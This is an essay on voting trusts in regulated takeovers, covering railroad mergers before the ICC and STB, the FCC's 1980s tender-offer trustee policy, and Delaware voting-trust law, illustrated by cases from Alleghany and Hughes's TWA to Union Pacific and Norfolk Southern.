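Suppose a bidder could cut its grain rates on a route where it competes with the railroad held in trust. The cut would earn the bidder 10 by winning traffic. It would cost the other railroad 14, because that railroad would lose some customers and have to charge the rest less. Most of the difference of 4 would go to shippers as lower rates. Whether the bidder makes the cut depends on how much of the other railroad it owns.

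| Bidder's share of the other railroad | Gain on its own line | Its share of the other's loss | Net | Does it cut rates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | +10 | Yes |
| Three-quarters, in trust | 10 | 10.5 | −0.5 | No |
| All, in trust | 10 | 14 | −4 | No |

The cut is no longer profitable once the bidder owns more than 10/14, or about 71 per cent, of the other railroad. Canadian National sought roughly three-quarters of Illinois Central in its 1998 tender offer.

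The trustee plays no part in this calculation. The bidder breaks no rule by leaving its rates alone, so the trustee has nothing to stop, and a regulator would have trouble noticing that the bidder had forgone a price cut.

The effect runs mostly in one direction. If the railroad in trust could earn 10 from a price cut that cost the bidder 14, its managers should make the cut, because a proper trust agreement requires the trustee to ignore the bidder's other interests. The railroad in trust therefore still competes with the bidder, but shippers on an overlapping route lose the bidder's more aggressive pricing.

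Canadian National replied that any softening of competition comes from the agreement to merge, since two companies that expect to become one have little reason to fight. The STB accepted part of this but thought that actual ownership would soften competition further. The example suggests that Canadian National and the STB were talking about different losses. If the 14 falls within the review period and the purchase price is fixed, a bidder that has only signed an agreement does not bear that loss, because the old shareholders still own the profits. If the other railroad loses a customer for the next ten years, the bidder expects to inherit most of that loss with or without a trust. But with a trust, the bidder bears the loss even if the merger fails, because the sale price is lower.

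Pittman extends the argument to railroads that connect instead of competing. Canadian Pacific and Norfolk Southern mostly met end to end, and an owner of both would want them to invest in track and yards that made it easier to exchange traffic with each other. Such investments last for decades, so if the STB refused the merger, the separated railroads would be left with facilities designed for a partnership that no longer existed.

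It is unclear how much any of this costs shippers. The STB cited economists who have shown why a stake in a competitor weakens the incentive to compete, but it did not identify a rate that rose under an earlier trust. Researchers could presumably look for such increases in the 144 trusts that, by Canadian Pacific's count, have been accepted. Until they do, the argument is a good reason for caution where routes overlap and a weaker one elsewhere.

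### The case for allowing them

William Clyburn was vice-chairman of the STB when it adopted the 2001 rule, and in June 2021 he argued that Canadian National's trust satisfied it. According to the summary in Jotup's *Electronic voting* (2021), he recalled that companies could previously use a trust without the STB's approval, and that the commissioners had wanted more authority over trusts and more openness about them. On this reading, the rule requires bidders to justify a trust in public, but the STB can still approve a good one.

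The STB said in 2001 that trusts should be rare, which weakens his argument. But he identifies a real difficulty in the decision. A voting trust mainly benefits the seller, who gets paid early, and the buyer, who gets the company. If those benefits are private and do not count, it is hard to see what a bidder could put forward. Canadian Pacific's trust would have faced the same objection without the exemption. Canadian National also weakened its own case by accepting that public benefits had to exceed the harms. The rule requires only consistency with the public interest, which a lawyer could plausibly read to mean no significant harm.

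Sellers also argue that a trust shifts risk from their shareholders to the bidder. A company that announces a merger may lose customers and employees while it waits for approval. If the deal then collapses, investors may suspect that the buyer found something wrong with the company. Pittman calls this the "Miss Havisham effect", after the jilted bride in Dickens. A trust pays the shareholders before any of this can happen and leaves the loss with the bidder, which chose the merger and should know its chances best. CSX, which filed in support of trusts in 2021, said that they lower costs and let bidders compete on equal terms.

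A trust does protect the shareholders, but it protects the company much less. Kansas City Southern would have faced just as long a period of uncertainty, with the same worried customers and staff. The risk might also have spread beyond Canadian National, because shippers served by only one railroad feared paying for the debt through higher rates. Canadian National's expert, Mark Zmijewski of the University of Chicago, projected that it could carry the debt even in the worst economic conditions. The STB did not reject his projection, but it preferred to avoid the risk by waiting. The Fertilizer Institute, which represents some of those shippers, added that if the companies were so confident of approval, the shareholders would only have to wait a little longer for a much better price.

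### Paying for the risk instead

Buyers in other industries manage the same delays through the merger contract. The most important substitute for a trust is the reverse termination fee, which gives the seller some protection without giving the buyer a claim on its competitor's profits. In the grain example, a bidder that has promised a fee but owns none of the other railroad still earns 10 by cutting its rates, so it cuts them.

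Pittman and the Justice Department list several other terms:

- A "ticking fee" raises the price if the deal closes after an agreed date, which pays shareholders for the wait.
- A "hell or high water" clause obliges the buyer to accept whatever conditions the regulator imposes.
- Interim operating covenants limit what the target may do before closing, so that the buyer gets roughly the company it agreed to buy.
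- A material adverse effect clause says who bears the loss if the target's business deteriorates badly in the meantime.

The alternatives to a trust also have problems. In 2001 the STB wanted buyers to stay free to reject conditions. A hell or high water clause takes that freedom away, yet the STB mentioned such clauses as an alternative in 2021. Interim covenants give the buyer some say over the target before approval. A fee covers only part of what the shareholders may lose.

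All of these terms also require a contract with the target's board. A hostile bidder has no such contract, but it can create a trust without the board's consent. When a regulator refuses trusts, the board can again argue that shareholders should distrust an offer the regulator may block. Union Pacific tried to deprive Santa Fe's directors of that argument in 1994. Pittman may be right that fees can replace trusts in friendly mergers, but they help a hostile bidder much less. Whether that matters depends on how often hostile railroad bids are worth having.

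### Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern

Union Pacific agreed in 2025 to buy Norfolk Southern for $85 billion, in a deal that relies on a fee. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Take 2* (2026) reports that, under the companies' amended application, Norfolk Southern could receive $2.5 billion if the deal falls through. That is about 3 per cent of the deal's value, so shareholders would still bear most of any large fall in the stock price. Union Pacific has not put Norfolk Southern into a trust. Its shares were still trading on the New York Stock Exchange in November 2026, which could not happen if a trustee held them all.

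This is the first merger to reach a full review under the 2001 rules, and the review has been slow. In January 2026 the STB rejected the original application as incomplete and asked for, among other things, the full merger agreement, including the terms on which Union Pacific could withdraw. The companies filed again on 30 April, and the STB accepted the new version in May but suspended the case while it waited for more information. It set a timetable on 18 August, according to Mondaq's *All Aboard! Surface Transportation Board (STB) Issues Procedural Schedule* (2026). Opponents had until 18 November to file comments, and the Justice Department had until 3 December to file any preliminary comments. The companies' answers are due on 16 February 2027, and the STB has yet to set a date for the public hearing.

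In September the STB denied requests from rival railroads and large shippers to end the merger review (Chiem, 2026, *STB Denies Bid To Halt UP-Norfolk Southern Merger Review*). Canadian Pacific Kansas City then made another attempt to stop it, based on remarks that Union Pacific's chief executive, Jim Vena, had made to shippers in March. He had told them he would probably charge those who opposed the merger "3 or 4 extra percent to teach you a lesson" (Baratta, 2026, *Union Pacific Tried to Conceal ‘Offhand’ Remarks Threatening Shippers*). Vena said he had been joking and apologised to anyone who had misunderstood him.

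RTTNews' *Union Pacific, Norfolk Southern Say Looking Forward To STB's Continued Evaluation* (2026) reports that by 20 November the two companies had asked the STB to continue its evaluation. In September they had said they expected to complete the merger in the second half of 2027, according to RTTNews' *Union Pacific, Norfolk Southern Merger Review Advances* (2026). If that estimate holds, Norfolk Southern's shareholders will have waited about two years for their money.

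## What did broadcast regulators do when the bid was hostile?

American radio and television stations need a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and a company that holds one cannot change hands without the FCC's consent. For a substantial change in ownership or control, the Communications Act requires public notice, a wait of at least thirty days, and a chance for outsiders to object and the applicant to reply. The FCC must also hold a hearing if an important question of fact is in dispute. Bork (1987), writing for the federal appeal court in Washington in *Office of Communication of United Church of Christ v. Federal Communications Commission*, described these steps and explained that the FCC thought they suited takeovers badly because fights for corporate control are usually decided by speed, measured in days or hours.

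The publisher MacFadden Holdings opened a hostile tender offer for the broadcaster John Blair & Company on 22 April 1986 and set it to expire twenty-seven days later, on 19 May, according to a court opinion published by vLex. The FCC's full review, known as the long form, allowed thirty days for public comment, ten for replies and five for rebuttal, according to FCC commissioner James Quello's *Technology explosion, deregulation provide many new challenges* (1985). MacFadden's offer would therefore have expired before the public comment period ended.

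A bidder can extend its offer, but the target's board can use the extra weeks to find a buyer it prefers or put its own plan to the shareholders. A buyer chosen by the board also needs the FCC's consent, but the board will wait for that consent. A slow review therefore favours the sitting board, even if the regulator has no view on who should own the company. The target can also use the review as a defence. Broadcasting (1986), a trade magazine, reported in May that Blair was questioning MacFadden's "character qualifications", which the FCC considers when it decides who may hold a licence.

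Hostile bids for broadcasters were rare before 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *FCC Seeks Legal Advice on Broadcast Takeover Policy* (1985) mentions one earlier attempt to take a publicly held broadcaster from its management. American Express bid in 1979 for McGraw-Hill, which owned four television stations, and withdrew before the FCC acted. By July 1985, CBS, Multimedia and Storer Communications were all the subject of takeover fights, and the FCC opened an inquiry into how to handle them. Its chairman, Mark Fowler, wanted the door to FCC approval to be "neither booby-trapped nor locked nor unattended".

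The staff suggested a review in two steps. The FCC would first quickly approve a trustee to gather the tendered shares on the bidder's behalf. It would then examine the bidder in full, with time for public comment. The staff pointed out that the ICC had used trustees in roughly similar railroad cases, and that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had regulated airlines, had used them too.

### Storer's shareholders try to replace the board

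The FCC had already found a quicker way to review proxy contests. In the spring of 1985 a committee of minority shareholders set out to replace Storer's board. Quello described the plan as electing eight new directors to cash in all the company's assets. On 22 April the FCC decided that any resulting change in control would not be "substantial", so it could use a modified version of its short-form review, which has no thirty-day wait. The appeal court heard the case on 2 May and upheld the FCC the same day. The court limited its opinion, published by Justia, to the specific circumstances of Storer.

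The FCC reasoned that a majority of the shareholders would keep ultimate legal control, since they could vote out the new board as easily as the old one. Quello, a former broadcaster, dissented. He thought control lay in practice with the managers, who ran the company's solicitation of proxies. He also objected to the FCC's wish to stay neutral between the two sides. He argued that the Act has no provision on neutrality in takeover fights but expressly requires notice and a waiting period when control changes.

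The Storer reasoning could not easily cover a tender offer, because a successful one transfers most of the shares to a new owner, while a proxy contest changes the directors but not the shareholders. The FCC needed some other way to let the bidder pay before the long form was finished.

### Eugene McCarthy collects the shares

The FCC used the two-step plan almost immediately, before the inquiry had produced a policy. Multimedia's managers had proposed to restructure the company, and its shareholders were due to meet. Jack Kent Cooke wanted to buy the company through a tender offer. If he had to complete the long form first, the shareholders might have to decide on the managers' plan before his offer was a real alternative. On 12 July 1985 the FCC allowed a trustee, Eugene McCarthy, to acquire the shares. According to Quello's *Summary of Dissenting Statement* (1985), the majority wanted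 to let shareholders consider both proposals at the same time.

If the offer succeeded, McCarthy would hold a majority of Multimedia's stock while the FCC reviewed Cooke under its long-form procedure. If the FCC rejected Cooke, McCarthy would have to sell the shares, or the company's individual properties, to the highest bidder.

The arrangement so far resembles a railroad trust, but McCarthy had much less power than a railroad trustee. The FCC majority said that control of Multimedia would "remain behind as a residuum" with the remaining shareholders and the incumbent directors and officers. The trustee would own most of the company but could not use his shares to vote out the board. He could act independently only if the managers forced him to by doing something "inconsistent with preserving assets". Presumably the FCC was thinking of a board that might sell off stations to spite the bidder.

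The FCC gave two legal grounds for postponing the long form. The first was that the trustee's powers were so limited that neither ownership nor control would change substantially. The second was section 309(f) of the Act, which lets the FCC authorise "temporary operations" without the usual wait, but only if it finds that extraordinary circumstances require them in the public interest and that delay would seriously prejudice that interest. The majority treated the coming shareholders' meeting as the extraordinary circumstance.

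### Quello's dissent

Quello (1985), in *Dissenting statement*, attacked both grounds. In Storer the FCC had found no substantial change because a majority of shareholders could still remove the board. Multimedia's shareholders would lose that power, yet the FCC again found no substantial change. The two conclusions are hard to reconcile. The majority also relied on the trusteeship being temporary, but Quello pointed out that if Cooke's application needed a hearing, McCarthy could remain in place for a full television licence term or longer.

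Quello's main objection to the Multimedia plan, which he compared to "a half-way pregnancy", was that the transfer could not be undone. If the FCC rejected Cooke, the trustee would have a duty to get the best price, and a controlling block sells for more than the same shares sold in small lots. The trustee would therefore sell the company to a new owner rather than return it to scattered public shareholders. In 1973 the FCC had let a trustee take two large blocks of stock in another case, but only because it could reverse the transfer if necessary.

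Quello was right that Multimedia as it had existed would be gone. That matters less if the Act's purpose is to prevent unqualified owners from controlling stations, because Cooke could not take control until the FCC had examined him, and a later buyer of the controlling block would also have to apply. Most of the old shareholders would have chosen to sell. But the public could still be harmed if the stations were badly run while the trustee held the shares, and Quello's other objections concerned that period.

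The trustee had to protect the value of the company's assets while staying out of its operations. Quello noted that some of a broadcaster's assets, such as its contracts with on-air talent, cannot be separated from its operations. If the directors decided not to renew a popular newsreader's contract, and the station seemed likely to lose much of its audience as a result, the trustee might fail in his duty to preserve the assets by doing nothing. But if he intervened, he would be deciding who read the news, although the FCC had not fully examined his qualifications to control a station.

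It was unclear who would settle such a dispute. The directors would have lost the support of the majority that had sold its shares, and the trustee who held those shares had orders not to interfere. The FCC did not specify whether the trustee should call a shareholders' meeting, go to a local court or come back to the FCC. Quello expected a local court to send the question back to the FCC, since the FCC had dictated the terms of the trust.

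The majority answered that the incumbents would remain in control and the trustee would step in only if management's conduct forced him to. That division was clear as long as everyone behaved well, but the directors would know that Cooke was likely to replace them if the FCC approved him, and until then the trustee could not vote them out for running the company badly. A railroad trustee, by contrast, can elect better directors. The FCC restricted McCarthy so tightly, in order to show that control had not changed, that the majority of the shares had almost no influence over the board.

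In August the FCC approved the same arrangement for a hostile bid by L. P. Media for the Evening News Association, with G. William Miller as trustee. Opponents argued that officers and directors might leave after a successful hostile offer. In a further *Dissenting Statement*, Quello (1985) complained that the majority answered only that "those who remain behind will continue to operate the stations" and hire replacements. He also saw no extraordinary circumstances, since no shareholders' meeting was approaching this time.

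Quello wanted a faster long form instead. The FCC would promise either to approve an application within ninety days or to send it to a hearing. To meet the deadline, it would accept only formal pleadings, limit their length and bar changes to the application. This proposal would have kept the legal order of approval before transfer and given a bidder a date to plan around. But ninety days is more than three times the length of MacFadden's first offer, and any case that went to a hearing would have taken longer. The proposal would not have helped Cooke if the managers' plan came to a vote first.

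Cooke did not acquire Multimedia. His bid ended in what Quello called greenmail, in which a company buys out an unwelcome bidder at a premium to end his bid. Quello had predicted this result, though he accepted that Cooke had not intended it. The first hostile bids for Storer and the Evening News Association had also ended by November 1985. By then the investment firm KKR was seeking to buy Storer, the newspaper group Gannett was seeking to buy the Evening News Association, and both buyers had filed the long form. Quello said at the time that no hostile takeover of a broadcaster had ever succeeded.

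The FCC's shortcuts evidently made it easier to start a contest, but no bidder who used them won control of any of the three companies. Shareholders may have welcomed the competition. Quello thought the contests themselves harmed broadcasting, because stations needed stability and long-range planning to serve their audiences.

### The 1986 policy and the fight for Blair

In 1986 the FCC turned these decisions into a general policy, the *Policy Statement on Tender Offers and Proxy Contests*. Proxy contests that did not substantially change control would get the expedited treatment used for Storer. In a tender offer, the FCC would give temporary authority to a "qualified, independent trustee", who could complete the purchase while the FCC reviewed the bidder. Section 309(f) limits such authority to 180 days at a time but lets the FCC renew it.

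The FCC now relied on section 309(f) alone for tender offers, so it no longer had to argue that the trustee controlled nothing. In Bork's summary of the policy, the trustee votes the shares and oversees the company's operations, subject to various limits. This is closer to a railroad trust, and it would have offered an answer to the Multimedia problem of directors whom nobody could remove. The FCC also suggested that the trustee's duty to the FCC overrode his contractual and fiduciary duties to the bidder.

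Other parts of the policy were less clear. State law normally governs companies and trusts, and Bork could not tell what would happen if a trustee used his position as controlling shareholder to exceed the FCC's limits. It also seemed that a bidder who bought shares gradually would have to give the trustee only the last purchase, which would otherwise give it control. For instance, if the FCC did not regard a 40 per cent stake as control, a bidder that then bought another 15 per cent might place only the 15 per cent in trust. It would keep the 40 per cent, still the largest single block of votes, while the FCC decided whether it was fit to control the stations.

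The Blair contest tested the new policy within months. Blair owned five television and eight radio stations. MacFadden offered $25 a share for the whole company and named Hugh L. Carey as trustee. On 2 June Blair signed a merger agreement with Reliance Capital Group, controlled by the investor Saul Steinberg. Reliance offered $27 a share in cash for 8 million of Blair's 11.5 million shares, and debentures (a form of corporate debt) for the rest. MacFadden then raised its offer to $30 a share in cash for 8 million shares, and preferred stock for the rest.

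The FCC turned down an application by MacFadden for temporary authority. Bork cites the decision as proof that approval was not automatic, but does not give the FCC's reasons. But the Los Angeles Times' *Macfadden Raises Hostile Bid for Blair* reported in June that the FCC had granted MacFadden's request to use a trustee. Both accounts could be correct if MacFadden was rejected at first and then submitted a better plan, as Reliance did a few weeks later.

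Reliance's tender offer closed on 3 July with about 90 per cent of Blair's shares, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reliance Capital Group was dealt a setback* (1986). The FCC then rejected Reliance's proposed trustee arrangement. Quello explains in *Statement of Commissioner James H. Quello* (1986) that Reliance had planned to use four Blair directors, which the FCC found inconsistent with its policy. Blair's board had just agreed to sell the company to Reliance, so the FCC probably doubted that its members would act independently of the buyer. Reliance said it would keep holding the tendered shares while it submitted a new plan. The FCC accepted the revised plan by the end of July, a decision that the Los Angeles Times' *Reliance cleared a major hurdle in its bid for Blair* (1986) called a blow to MacFadden.

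For several weeks, Reliance had about nine-tenths of Blair's shares and no approved trustee to hold them. The FCC ruled that Reliance had not broken the Act or the takeover policy by accepting the shares for purchase before it had temporary authority. Quello thought these were close questions. He would not have refused Reliance for what it had already done, but he objected to the FCC announcing that later bidders could do the same. His objection was strong, and the railroad guidelines avoid the problem by having the bidder set up the trust first.

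Quello also thought that the FCC, in trying to remain neutral, had become "totally mired in corporate takeover battles". By his count, it had refused temporary authority twice in the Blair fight, presumably once for each bidder. Each ruling affected a contest in which the other side was still bidding. The FCC could speed up its review, but its decisions would still affect who won.

### A challenge that came too early

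Radio and television audience groups, led by the United Church of Christ's Office of Communication, asked the federal appeals court to strike down the policy. They argued that tender offers were too common to be "extraordinary" and had nothing to do with "operations", since the stations would stay on the air either way.

The groups' main complaint was about the public's right to object. Under the long form, a group could argue either that a station's owner had served the community too badly to have a licence worth transferring, or that the owner had served it so well that the bidder would be a step down. But by the time the second step began, the trustee would be the licensee. The Act bars the FCC from comparing the proposed owner with anyone except the current licensee, so the groups feared that nobody would be allowed to mention the old owner's record. They also thought that a trustee might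 let programmes deteriorate, and that the FCC would be reluctant to refuse a bidder if that meant unwinding a completed purchase. The STB later had a similar worry about forced sales of railroads.

The court dismissed the case in August 1987 without upholding the policy, because the case was not ripe, meaning that it had come too early for a court to decide. Bork wrote for the majority that the FCC had promised only to follow a framework and could depart from it in any given case. He expressly left open whether section 309(f) covered every tender offer, some, or none, and thought a court could judge that better with a real bid in front of it.

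The dispute about the old owner's record was also unsettled. At the hearing, the FCC's lawyers suggested that the agency might stop considering a target's good service in transfer cases, and that the public could probably raise bad service in other ways. If so, the injury the groups feared most might never occur, or at least the trustee would not cause it. Bork saw no hardship in making the groups wait, since they could challenge the next application for temporary authority and the court was used to urgent appeals.

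Chief Judge Wald dissented, seeing a pure question of law that a particular takeover would do little to clarify. The FCC had written that it "will grant" temporary authority to a suitable trustee, which she read as a strong presumption even though the agency had kept some discretion. She also doubted that waiting would produce a better decision, because the next case would arrive during a takeover, when the judges would have to hurry and the bid might collapse before they could rule. The FCC had asked for a decision, partly because legal uncertainty could affect the market it regulated. Bork acknowledged that the uncertainty might deter bidders, but none of them was a party to the case.

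On the merits, Wald would have held that the policy went beyond the FCC's powers. She read section 309(f) as a way to put or keep stations on the air temporarily so that they could inform the public about disasters or extraordinary political events. She did not think the FCC could use it to avoid the ordinary procedure simply because that procedure was too slow for takeovers. She accepted that the policy might be "extremely wise", but thought only Congress could authorise it.

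Wald and Quello seem to have the better reading of the statute. Temporary authority was supposed to be needed for "operations", but in these cases the stations were already operating, and the urgency came from the bidder's purchase. The FCC had the better practical argument, because the long form gave incumbents an advantage unrelated to which owner would serve the public. In *Hostile Tender Offers For Companies Holding Licenses*, Stephen Sewell (1996) defended the policy as both grounded in the statute and needed in practice. He also acknowledged that its legality and effectiveness were still in dispute nine years after the court's ruling.

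It is unclear how often bidders have used the procedure since 1987, or whether the FCC would still follow it. The 1987 decision left the policy in place without approving it, and the FCC had always reserved the right to depart from it in particular cases. The FCC could therefore revive the procedure or ignore it in the next hostile bid, and a bidder who relied on it would risk a lawsuit over the question the court left open.

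The procedure can also be useless when one family controls a broadcaster's votes. In November 2025 the station owner Sinclair disclosed a stake in its smaller rival Scripps and, as Poynter (2025) reported, argued that broadcasters needed to merge to compete with large technology and media companies. Scripps's board promised to protect the company from "opportunistic actions". According to iTiger's *Sinclair makes a move for Scripps* (2025), Sinclair owned 8.2 per cent of the stock, but the Scripps family held voting control. Sinclair could not have won control by buying the public's shares, so a trustee collecting those shares would not have helped unless the family agreed to sell.

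## How is a trust lost, and what happens to the company in it?

A voting trust ends as planned when the regulator approves the purchase and the bidder takes the shares. It can also end or fail in six other ways.

| How the trust ends or fails | What triggers it | Who has the votes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| It was never valid | The parties skip a step the law requires | The shareholders who signed the agreement |
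| Its term runs out | The date in the agreement passes | The certificate holders, unless they agree to extend it |
| The owner's influence leaks in | The company's managers start to follow the owner's wishes | The trustee on paper, but partly the owner in practice |
| The trustee leaves | It resigns, or breaks the agreement and loses the post | A successor trustee |
| The regulator refuses approval | The refusal becomes final | The trustee until the sale, then the buyer |
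| The owner sells out | The owner finds a buyer | The buyer |

More than one of these can happen to the same trust. In less than five years, the trust over the Southern Pacific railroad changed trustees, was suspected of leaking, and ended in a forced sale.

### Paperwork that matters

Whether a voting trust exists depends on state law. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the rules are in section 218 of the General Corporation Law. The agreement must be in writing, and the shareholders must transfer their shares to the trustee. A copy must go to the company's registered office or main place of business, where any shareholder or beneficiary of the trust can read it. The company then issues the shares in the trustee's name, and its stock ledger must record that the trustee holds them under a voting trust. Any amendment must also be in writing, with a copy delivered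 in the same way.

Otherwise the parties can write almost any terms they like. If there are several trustees and the agreement does not say how they should vote, a majority decides. Trustees are liable for their votes only if they commit malfeasance individually, the standard the Erie's trustees wrote for themselves in 1896. Delaware dropped its ten-year limit on voting trusts in 1994, so a trust now lasts as long as its agreement says.

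In *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1957), the Delaware Supreme Court considered a case in which shareholders had skipped these steps. Six shareholders of the American Independent Oil Company, who together held just over half the shares, had agreed in 1950 to give their votes to eight agents for ten years. The agents were to vote these shares as a block. Seven of the eight had to agree on each vote, and an arbitrator would decide if they could not. The shareholders signed their certificates and handed them to the agents, but the company's books still listed the shareholders as owners, and nobody filed a copy of the agreement in Delaware.

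The court held that the agreement was a voting trust, though it wasn't labeled as one, because it separated the votes from ownership, could not be revoked for a fixed period, and was meant to win control of the company. It violated the statute on voting trusts, so it was void, and the six shareholders regained their votes. The court explained that the statute exists to prevent secret combinations of shareholders from taking control at the expense of everyone else, who can't protect themselves against an agreement they have never seen.

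A similar agreement would have a better chance today, because section 218 now also permits ordinary written voting agreements and does not invalidate other lawful arrangements. But a bidder that needs a trust to satisfy a regulator still has to transfer the shares.

The holding company Alleghany tried to buy control of the Western Pacific Railroad from the James Foundation in February 1951. The sale fell through, and Alleghany sued, claiming it had a binding contract. Alleghany already controlled the Chesapeake & Ohio, so it needed approval from the Interstate Commerce Commission to control another railroad, and the terms of sale allowed only three business days for delivery. On appeal, *Alleghany Corp. et al. v. James Foundation of New York, Inc* (Frank, 1954) held that Alleghany had not shown it could get approval in time, and that no court should enforce an illegal purchase.

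Alleghany replied that it had meant to put the shares straight into a voting trust with the Chase National Bank, which had held its other railroad shares since 1945. Frank was not persuaded. The ICC had never approved such purchases in advance, and no evidence showed that anyone at Alleghany had told Chase about the plan, though an Alleghany officer had asked Chase to accept the same shares as collateral for a loan. Robert Young, who ran Alleghany, had also testified that the purchase was a step towards the transcontinental railroad system he had always wanted, and he could not have built one while a bank voted the shares.

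The judges also asked whether Chase itself would break the law if it held controlling blocks of several railroads at once, though they did not have to answer. The question is a good one because a single trustee for several competitors would have the common control that the trusts are supposed to prevent.

### New York Central: the owner sells during the fight

Chase held New York Central shares in trust for Alleghany, which had bought 400,000 of them by 1947 and passed the trust certificates to the Chesapeake & Ohio. In 1948 the ICC refused to release the shares or to let Young sit on both railroads' boards. Young had said he hoped to bring the two under common management through "persuasive powers" over the other directors.

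By early 1954 Chase held 800,000 shares, about 12 per cent of the New York Central and the largest single block. Young had asked to be chairman, the board had turned him down, and he had started a proxy contest to replace it. According to Time's *Railroads*, Chase's president, Percy Ebbott, was one of the directors who had rejected him, so the bank might well have voted against Young. Chase met the ICC's only requirement, independence from the shares' owner, but it had a close tie to the board that Young was trying to remove.

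By then Young had sold his interest in the Chesapeake & Ohio to Cyrus Eaton. The railroad sold its whole block of shares for $20 million to two Texas oilmen, Clint Murchison and Sid Richardson, both close friends of Young. The sale took the shares out of the trust. The ICC had wanted a trustee because one railroad owned shares in another, and the new owners were private investors.

The New York Central's managers refused to let the Texans vote. Time's *Industry* reported that the ICC's J. Monroe Johnson saw nothing wrong with the deal and told a congressional committee that Young could have bought the shares himself. The Texans did vote them, and Young won by 1,067,000 votes, according to Time. If every other shareholder had voted the same way, the result would have depended on what happened to the block:

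| The 800,000 shares | Young's margin |
|---|---|
| Vote for Young, as they did | Wins by 1,067,000 |
| Do not vote | Wins by 267,000 |
| Vote against Young | Loses by 533,000 |

The managers could therefore have kept the Texans from voting and still lost. They needed Chase to keep the shares and vote for them.

Canadian National's 1998 agreement also allowed an early sale to any buyer unconnected to the owner. That condition is enough for a regulator, but it does not protect the other side in a proxy contest. Murchison had no obvious tie to Eaton's railroad but several to Young, including a joint purchase of a shipping line in 1951, for which Murchison had borrowed his share of the money from Alleghany. An agreement meant to keep a block of votes neutral would have to exclude buyers connected to any contestant. Time reported that a Senate subcommittee questioned Young about the deal in 1955,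 after he had gained control of the contested railroad.

### Howard Hughes loses an airline

Lenders, like regulators, can demand a voting trust. Howard Hughes owned about 78 per cent of Trans World Airlines (TWA) through his Hughes Tool Company. In 1960 the airline needed money for its new jets, and a group of banks and insurance companies agreed to lend about $165 million on the condition that Hughes first put his shares in a voting trust for ten years.

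The lenders chose two of the three trustees: Ernest Breech, a former chairman of Ford, and Irving Olds, a former chairman of U.S. Steel. Hughes's company chose the third. In a railroad trust the owner normally picks the trustee and writes the trustee's instructions, but here the lenders' trustees could outvote the owner's. From the end of 1960 they decided who sat on TWA's board.

In June 1961, under its new management, TWA sued Hughes and Hughes Tool under the antitrust laws, claiming they had forced it to get its aircraft only through Hughes Tool. Hughes still owned more than three-quarters of TWA. He would have paid any damages himself, and part of the money would have gone to the other shareholders. But he couldn't call off the suit, because he couldn't replace the directors. He refused to appear for questioning, and in 1963 the court entered a default judgment for TWA.

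Hughes sold all his TWA shares, about 6.6 million, to the public in May 1966 at $86 each, which left him with about $546 million after the underwriters took their share. The buyers received the voting rights, more than four years before the trust was due to expire. In 1973, seven years after the sale, the US Supreme Court threw out TWA's award, by then about $145 million, in *Hughes Tool Co. v. Trans World Airlines*. It held that the Civil Aeronautics Board had approved Hughes's control of the airline and the disputed transactions, which made them exempt from the antitrust laws.

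The lenders got the board they wanted, one they trusted to run the airline that owed them money. Hughes kept the full economic benefit of his shares, as a voting trust provides, and sold them for a very large sum, but he never got the votes back. An owner who puts a company in trust should expect the trustees' board to act in the company's interest, even if that means suing him.

### The Southern Pacific goes into trust

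The owners of two competing western railroads, the Santa Fe and the Southern Pacific, agreed to combine in 1983. They merged their holding companies into a new parent, Santa Fe Southern Pacific, and planned to ask the ICC afterwards for permission to merge the railroads. The new parent would control the Santa Fe, and the Valley National Bank of Arizona would hold the Southern Pacific's shares as trustee.

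Rival railroads objected. The Missouri-Kansas-Texas feared that the two companies would close the routes they shared with it and send the traffic to each other. Union Pacific thought the Southern Pacific's managers would lose the will to compete with the Santa Fe, and complained of a "brain drain" because four of the railroad's 19 officers were leaving to work for the new parent.

The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) blocked the holding companies' merger for a few days in December and then allowed it. In *Santa Fe Southern Pacific Corporation—Control—Southern Pacific Transportation Company* (1983), the ICC wrote that it would not have encouraged them to merge so early but could find nothing unlawful in it. It conceded that a railroad may compete less hard with a prospective partner, but said that no merger could ever take place if that were a reason to refuse. All 19 officers, including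 the four, could have resigned at any time, and the ICC could not have stopped them.

That was true, but officers who leave for a rival's parent take their knowledge of customers and prices with them. The ICC evidently saw this, because it dealt with it in the first of its conditions:

- Former Southern Pacific officers could not use confidential information, such as customers' names and contract terms, to help the Santa Fe compete with their old railroad. They also had to stay out of decisions about that competition.
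- Officers who stayed could not receive anything whose value depended on the parent's profits, such as its stock options, unless the ICC approved.
- The parent had to support the Southern Pacific financially if it needed help, and it could not hire away officers the railroad could not do without.
- The companies had to accept, without reservation, that the ICC could change the trust at any time.

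In its 2016 letter to Congress, the Surface Transportation Board recalled that the ICC had approved this trust with "deep reservations". The ban on stock options was probably the most useful condition, because it removed a reason for the Southern Pacific's managers to favour the parent. It was also much easier to check than whether an executive was using what he remembered from his last job.

### Influence over the railroad

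In November 1986 the parent announced a major restructuring of both railroads. Because the parent was not supposed to be running the Southern Pacific, the chairman of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) ordered an informal investigation. The results appear in the ICC's February 1987 decision, which has the same title as the first decision.

The investigators looked at 1985 and 1986 and found signs that the parent might have influenced the timing and amount of some of the Southern Pacific's write-downs. A write-down records an asset's loss of value and usually lowers reported profit in the year the company takes it, so an owner has reasons to care about the date. The investigators also found that the railroad had given the parent information it should have withheld, but they found no evidence of harm to competition. The ICC concluded that the trust had not insulated the railroad "to the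 extent we originally intended".

Valley National had been the trustee for most of this period. It resigned on 1 August 1986, a week after the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) voted against the merger. Valley National gave no reason in its resignation letter, which the ICC circulated that month, and the ICC did not connect the resignation with the alleged influence. The LaSalle National Bank of Chicago took over on 1 October. Voting control passed from one bank to the other without returning to the owner, as it should whether a trustee resigns or the settlor removes it for a material violation.

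The ICC kept the trust in place and set out its expectations. The two companies could discuss the merger application and the matters competing railroads normally discuss, but little else. The trustee had to examine the information they exchanged and stop anything that could harm the Southern Pacific or help the Santa Fe compete with it. The ICC said the trustee's duties were not merely custodial. By then the trust was three years old and the ICC had already refused the merger, so the instructions came too late for most of the period they were meant to cover.

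Employees who had lost their jobs tried to prove that the parent had been in charge. Two former managers sued under state law, and a jury found that the parent had wrongfully interfered with their relationship with the Southern Pacific. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 1989. It acknowledged that the parent had given the railroad no direct orders, but the Southern Pacific had been willing to look for ways to satisfy the cost-cutting wishes of a group that seemed "only a regulatory approval away" from controlling it.

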